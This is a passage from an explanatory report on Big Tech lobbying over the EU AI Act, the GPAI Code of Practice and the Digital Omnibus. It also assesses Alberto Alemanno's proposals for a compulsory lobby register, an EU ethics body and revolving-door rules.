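Model developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Everyone else attended large online meetings, where they could not speak freely and had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", and they were outnumbered. Only some 30 of the nearly 400 organisations that took part were model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl.

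Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group. There was some reason to treat developers differently, since they were the ones who would have to apply the Code, and they could refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all.

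The link between lobbying and the text is closer here than in the Act itself. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for developers' assessment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be optional, and the third draft moved that risk to the optional list. Both companies had also objected to a duty to check the copyright status of other firms' datasets, which the third draft replaced with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

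The drafters may have had legal reasons for the first change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. Several MEPs rejected this reading. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, they wrote that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were systemic risks under the trilogue deal, and that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic".

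The US government, as well as the companies, was pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights group that had wanted stronger transparency, saw progress in it, while Meta refused to sign.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission split the Digital Omnibus into two parts, and the part on AI is already law. The Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect in July.

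It postpones the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also bans tools that create fake nude images of people. The duties on general-purpose models remain, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

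Companies wanted more time, but there was also a practical case for the delay, because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This part of the package left the rules that bind large technology companies most directly almost unchanged, which would be surprising if those companies had written it.

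They have more to gain from the part on data, which is not yet law. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 21 October 2026 the Council backed a rule that would let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Many developers already rely on this ground, but its legality is disputed, and the new rule would settle the question in their favour. But the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

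The companies lobbied hard on the omnibus package. Google alone had 22 meetings about it, by the Financial Times' count. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that it was largely the result of such lobbying, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, published for LobbyControl an email that Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, Martin Ruby, sent to a Danish official in March 2026. Ruby wrote that he had heard the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and he asked for time to discuss it. Cyprus was chairing the Council at the time and had led an attempt to remove the most far-reaching changes. By October, under Ireland's chairmanship and with German support, the governments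 had restored many of them.

Duffy attributes the reversal to a lobbying campaign that Ireland and Germany supported. The email proves that Meta was following a closed negotiation and trying to influence it, but not that Meta succeeded. The companies were lobbying under both chairs, so the change of chair and Germany's position must explain part of the result. As in 2023, national interests favored the same outcome as the lobbying, since Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large American technology companies.

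The closest thing to a denial from the Commission concerns a different package, the omnibus on sustainability rules. In October 2026 the anti-corruption group Transparency International accused two EU politicians of giving American companies privileged access during that reform while barely consulting small firms and civil society. The Commission rejected the criticism, according to *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026).

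The Parliament expects to adopt its position on the data rules in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The final text will then depend on another trilogue.

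## Which transparency reforms does Alemanno propose, and would they have made a difference?

Alemanno and The Good Lobby have proposed many changes to how the EU handles lobbying and ethics. All of them are general. No proposal that he wrote for the AI Act has turned up, so the useful test is what each would have changed in 2023. The main ones are:

- An ethics body that can investigate and punish misconduct in any EU institution. Alemanno (2021), in *Legal Study on an EU Ethics Body*, designed one, and Alemanno (2023), in *How to Make EU Decision Makers Act Ethically?*, proposed it again.
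- Tighter rules on the revolving door. He called for these in the 2023 chapter and returned to the subject in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Enduring Ethical Deficit in the Aftermath of Huawei* (2025), where he also criticised MEPs' side jobs.
- A lobby register with the force of law, publication of all lobbying meetings, and disclosure of lobbying by foreign governments. These demands appear in The Good Lobby's *European Parliament scandal highlights urgent need for reforms*, a statement of December 2022. It quotes Alemanno on the scandal but presents the demands as the organisation's.
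- Fairer consultations, a standing citizens' panel and expert help for non-profits, which he has argued for in various forms since 2017.

Transparency campaigners commonly demand open trilogue documents and a legislative footprint, which is a published record of whom lawmakers consulted on a law and what text those people proposed. No call by Alemanno for either has been found.

### A register with the force of law

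The Transparency Register rests on an agreement between the EU institutions, which is a weak basis for punishing lobbyists who don't register. The Good Lobby wants legislation to make registration compulsory, and more resources for the register. It also wants every institution to meet only registered lobbyists and to publish all the meetings on one website linked to the register. Anyone could then look up Google's lobbying budget and meetings in one place.

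The website's usefulness would depend on the accuracy of its data. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) called stronger checks on what lobbyists declare "long overdue".

The reform would have added little to the public record of meetings with commissioners in 2023. Google's ten meetings with commissioners and their staff were already listed, though the entries could be as uninformative as the one for Barroso's 2017 meeting.

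Publishing meetings would have revealed more about lower-ranking Commission officials and ordinary MEPs, who did not yet have to disclose theirs. A consumer group that saw the American Chamber of Commerce's seven meetings in March could have asked MEPs for meetings of its own before the June vote, though the MEPs could have refused.

Some of these reforms have since taken effect. All MEPs now have to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists and foreign authorities, and since January 2025 the Commission's rule has covered all its managers. But the register still appears to be based on the 2021 agreement. The Financial Times also counted 29,000 meetings between MEPs and unregistered organisations. Some of those organisations may not have needed to register, but the count suggests that MEPs are far from meeting only registered lobbyists.

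### What would have stayed hidden

The most important lobbying of late 2023 took place in national capitals, where these reforms would have had little effect.

| Route in 2023 | What EU rules required | What The Good Lobby's proposals would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Google meets a commissioner | Date, organisation and subject | Little |
| A company meets a lower-ranking Commission official | Nothing | A published entry |
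| Google, Microsoft and Meta send proposed wording to national governments | Nothing | Nothing |
| Aleph Alpha meets German ministers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral dines with President Macron | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cédric O, a former minister, lobbies in Paris | Nothing | Nothing |

Alemanno's legal work helps explain the gap. In the 2021 study, he pointed out that agreements between EU institutions can bind only those institutions and cannot impose duties on national authorities. He was writing about the ethics body, but the register has the same limit. A law could in principle reach further, but national governments would have to vote for rules that exposed their own meetings.

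Disclosure in the capitals therefore depends on national law and on watchdogs, which may report late. On 12 March 2024, the day before the Parliament's final vote, a press release by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its French and German partners drew attention to Aleph Alpha's 12 high-level meetings.

A legislative footprint that covered the Council would have done more, because it would have shown Meta's 134 pages of suggested wording next to the text that governments later supported. In *From Transparency to Deliberation*, Bitonti proposes a version of this in which policymakers would hear all sides on a digital platform, then document and justify their decision in light of that discussion.

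Publishing trilogue documents would have helped too. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in Emilio De Capitani's case against the Parliament that the institutions cannot automatically withhold the tables in which negotiators record draft compromises. But someone has to request them, and the answer can arrive after that stage of the negotiations has passed.

Publishing the drafts would mostly help groups without contacts in the closed talks, even if some of the bargaining moved elsewhere. Large companies often seem to know what is happening in such talks anyway, as Meta did with the omnibus in 2026. The usual objection, and a serious one, is that negotiators who must publish their drafts will bargain by telephone or in informal meetings beforehand. The French, German and Italian paper of November 2023 was itself informal, and the public learned of it through the press. Quick publication could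 even favour companies, which have the staff to answer a new draft overnight.

### The ethics body

Alemanno has had the most influence on the idea of the ethics body. The German Green MEP Daniel Freund asked him for the 2021 study, which starts from the problem that each institution polices its own members. In the Parliament, the president does this, despite also belonging to a party. Alemanno told Zsiros (2025), in *EU Parliament ethics system 'not fit for the job', EU expert says*, that presidents have no political incentive to enforce rules that could hurt their own side.

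The study compared ethics bodies in several countries, and Alemanno drew most on France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, which had 57 staff and a budget of 7.3 million euros in 2020. His EU version would collect declarations of interests from politicians and staff and check whether they were true. It could open investigations itself, including after a tip from an anti-corruption group, and impose lighter penalties on politicians, such as financial ones. Existing bodies would keep the power to remove politicians from office. The EU institutions could also let the new body enforce the lobbying rules.

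Alemanno looked for a legal basis in three articles of the EU treaties:

- Article 298 allows laws on the EU's administration, but MEPs and commissioners are not part of the administration.
- Article 352 lets the EU act where the treaties give it no specific power, but every government has to agree.
- Article 295 lets the institutions make binding agreements with each other.

He chose Article 295 as the most practical option. This choice made the body easier to create but left it dependent on the cooperation of the institutions it was meant to watch.

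In September 2021 the European Parliament called for a body along these lines, with nine members, a third of them former judges, auditors and ombudsmen, according to its *Parliament calls for EU Independent Ethics Body*. Little happened until the Qatargate scandal of December 2022, when Belgian prosecutors charged a vice-president of the Parliament and three others over suspected bribes from Qatar. Within a week, MEPs voted 541 to two to demand the body.

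The agreement that the Parliament approved in April 2024, by 301 votes to 216, set up a much weaker ethics body. It writes common minimum standards on matters such as gifts, side jobs and contacts with lobbyists. Each institution then assesses its own rules against them, with advice from five independent experts. In *TI EU view on European Parliament ethics body vote*, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2024) objected for Transparency International that the body could neither monitor MEPs nor punish them. This arrangement is almost the reverse of Alemanno's design, since his study had argued that EU case law would let such a body enforce existing standards but not write new ones.

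Even this body has never met. In May 2025 conservative and right-wing MEPs on the constitutional affairs committee voted down the change to internal rules that the Parliament needed to take part. According to *MEPs Block Interinstitutional Ethics Body* (Wahl, 2025), they objected to an outside body regulating the Parliament's internal affairs and said it would stigmatise politicians who had not been found guilty of anything. They preferred to strengthen the EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor, and began work on an internal disciplinary body.

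Alemanno answers both points. He argues that an MEP's independence has limits, and cites the Dennekamp case, in which the General Court rejected the Parliament's claim that naming MEPs in a pension scheme would undermine their independence. The anti-fraud office deals only with serious misconduct, so in his study he assigned the new body the cases the office does not take up.

By November 2026 every other participating institution had approved the five experts, and Ireland, which chairs the Council, had invited the Parliament to a first meeting in December. Alemanno (2026) reports in *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe’s New Right* that the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, blocked a fast-track endorsement. Lóránt Vincze, the EPP's lead MEP on the matter, said the body "cannot be revived". Alemanno replies that only another vote of the full Parliament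 can end the Parliament's participation, and that it risks a court case for failing to act. He may be right about the law, but he is defending a project he helped to design. Even if a court ruled against the Parliament, the body would still have no power to investigate.

Even an ethics body with all the powers described in Alemanno's 2021 study would have made little difference to the AI Act. None of the main lobbying episodes of 2023 centred on an alleged breach of ethics rules by an EU politician or official. The body could have checked whether MEPs disclosed the meetings they were supposed to, if the institutions had given it that job. It might also have examined the suspicion that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

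The scandal over the Chinese technology company Huawei is a better case for it. In March 2025 Belgian investigators searched the company's Brussels offices on suspicion that it had bribed MEPs and their assistants with gifts, football tickets and trips to China. Huawei denies wrongdoing. Alemanno argued on Verfassungsblog that the Parliament already had rules against such conduct but lacked an independent authority to enforce them.

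### Former ministers and former lobbyists

After Qatargate, the Parliament barred former MEPs from lobbying it during their first six months out of office. Alemanno considers this nearly useless, because those are usually the quietest six months of a new Parliament. Transparency International EU also called for a "meaningful" period in *Qatargate reforms European Parliament fails its first big test* (2023), to stop former MEPs from profiting from their access to old colleagues.

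A longer cooling-off period for MEPs or commissioners would not have affected Cédric O, who had held office in France. France already had the kind of authority that Alemanno wants for the EU, but its restrictions on O did not keep him off the government's AI advisory committee, because a ban on private lobbying does not stop a government from asking a former minister for advice.

Aura Salla's case raises the opposite problem, that of a lobbyist who became a lawmaker. Alemanno's 2021 study had named her as a revolving-door case after she left the Commission's staff for Facebook, now Meta. She headed the company's EU lobbying from May 2020 to April 2023 and later became an MEP. In February 2026 the Parliament's industry committee made her its rapporteur on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend privacy rules that she had lobbied on for Meta.

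Two weeks later The Good Lobby and six other groups asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. In their letter, published in full in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), they allege that Salla failed to list her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest when she took on the role. They also say that she met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025. No public reply from Salla or the committee has turned up.

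Salla's career was publicly known, and the groups had a record of her meetings with Meta, but no independent authority could rule on their complaint. Alemanno's proposed ethics body could have done so. A cooling-off period would probably not have helped. The EU's two-year limit for former commissioners, if applied to lobbyists entering politics, would have expired in April 2025.

Barring former lobbyists from working on laws they once lobbied on would also affect people on Alemanno's side. Freund campaigned for Transparency International, which wanted an EU ethics body, before he became an MEP and led the Parliament's work on creating one. Unlike Transparency International, Meta had a large financial interest in the law it lobbied on. But a rule would have to spell out that difference, and MEPs would disagree about which interests should count.

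### The Ombudsman's inquiry

A European Ombudsman inquiry into the omnibus on sustainability rules supports Alemanno's complaint about skipped consultations. The inquiry opened in May 2025 after eight civil society groups complained. The Commission said the matter was urgent, which its own rules accept as a reason to skip some steps. The Ombudsman combined the case with two others, on farming and migrant smuggling, and in November 2025 found maladministration, citing "a number of procedural shortcomings" across the three (European Ombudsman, 2025, *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*).

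The Commission responded only in February 2026, according to the Brussels Times article *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. The Ombudsman closed the case on 23 June with the note "no further inquiries justified". The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission but cannot cancel a proposal.

The inquiry did not cover the Digital Omnibus. The Salla letter obscures this by citing the Ombudsman to support its claim that the Commission broke its rules on the digital package. The complaint may be justified, but the Ombudsman has not ruled on it.

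Stricter consultation rules would have made little difference to the AI Act, because the Parliament added the rules for foundation models long after the Commission's consultation had ended.

### Does disclosure make access more equal?

Bitonti argues that disclosure alone does little about unequal power. Publishing a list of meetings doesn't give groups with less money the means to hire an engineer who can answer Meta's 134 pages. The list also can't embarrass anyone unless people read it, and in 2023 most of those who did worked for a few small watchdogs.

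Alemanno largely agrees, so he also wants to help civil society take part. Others would go further. Bitonti wants a register of everyone with an interest in a law, so that policymakers can see who is missing. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, would require governments to hold local forums before they adopt national AI plans, with special efforts to reach migrants, rural residents and people on low incomes. He also wants an observatory independent of industry to study how AI systems affect people in different regions.

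These ideas might have improved the consultations on the AI Act and the Code of Practice. They seem less likely to have changed the meetings in Paris and Berlin, where ministers chose whom to see and wanted to help their countries' AI companies. Disclosing those meetings at the time might at least have made it awkward for ministers to hear only one side.

Companies can fairly reply that advocacy groups are lobbyists too. The website that carries Giufrè (2026), *Europe wants one rulebook for kids online. Who's helping write it?*, shows that The Good Lobby sells consulting and training and asks for donations. The book on Musk that Alemanno and Veraldi edited acknowledges funding from a Commission-supported project, so public money from an institution that Alemanno tries to influence helped pay for some of his work.

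This is a good reason to apply the same rules to everyone, as the register already does in part. Non-profits that lobby the EU have to declare their main sources of funding and name their largest donors. The compulsory register that The Good Lobby wants would also cover the organisation itself.
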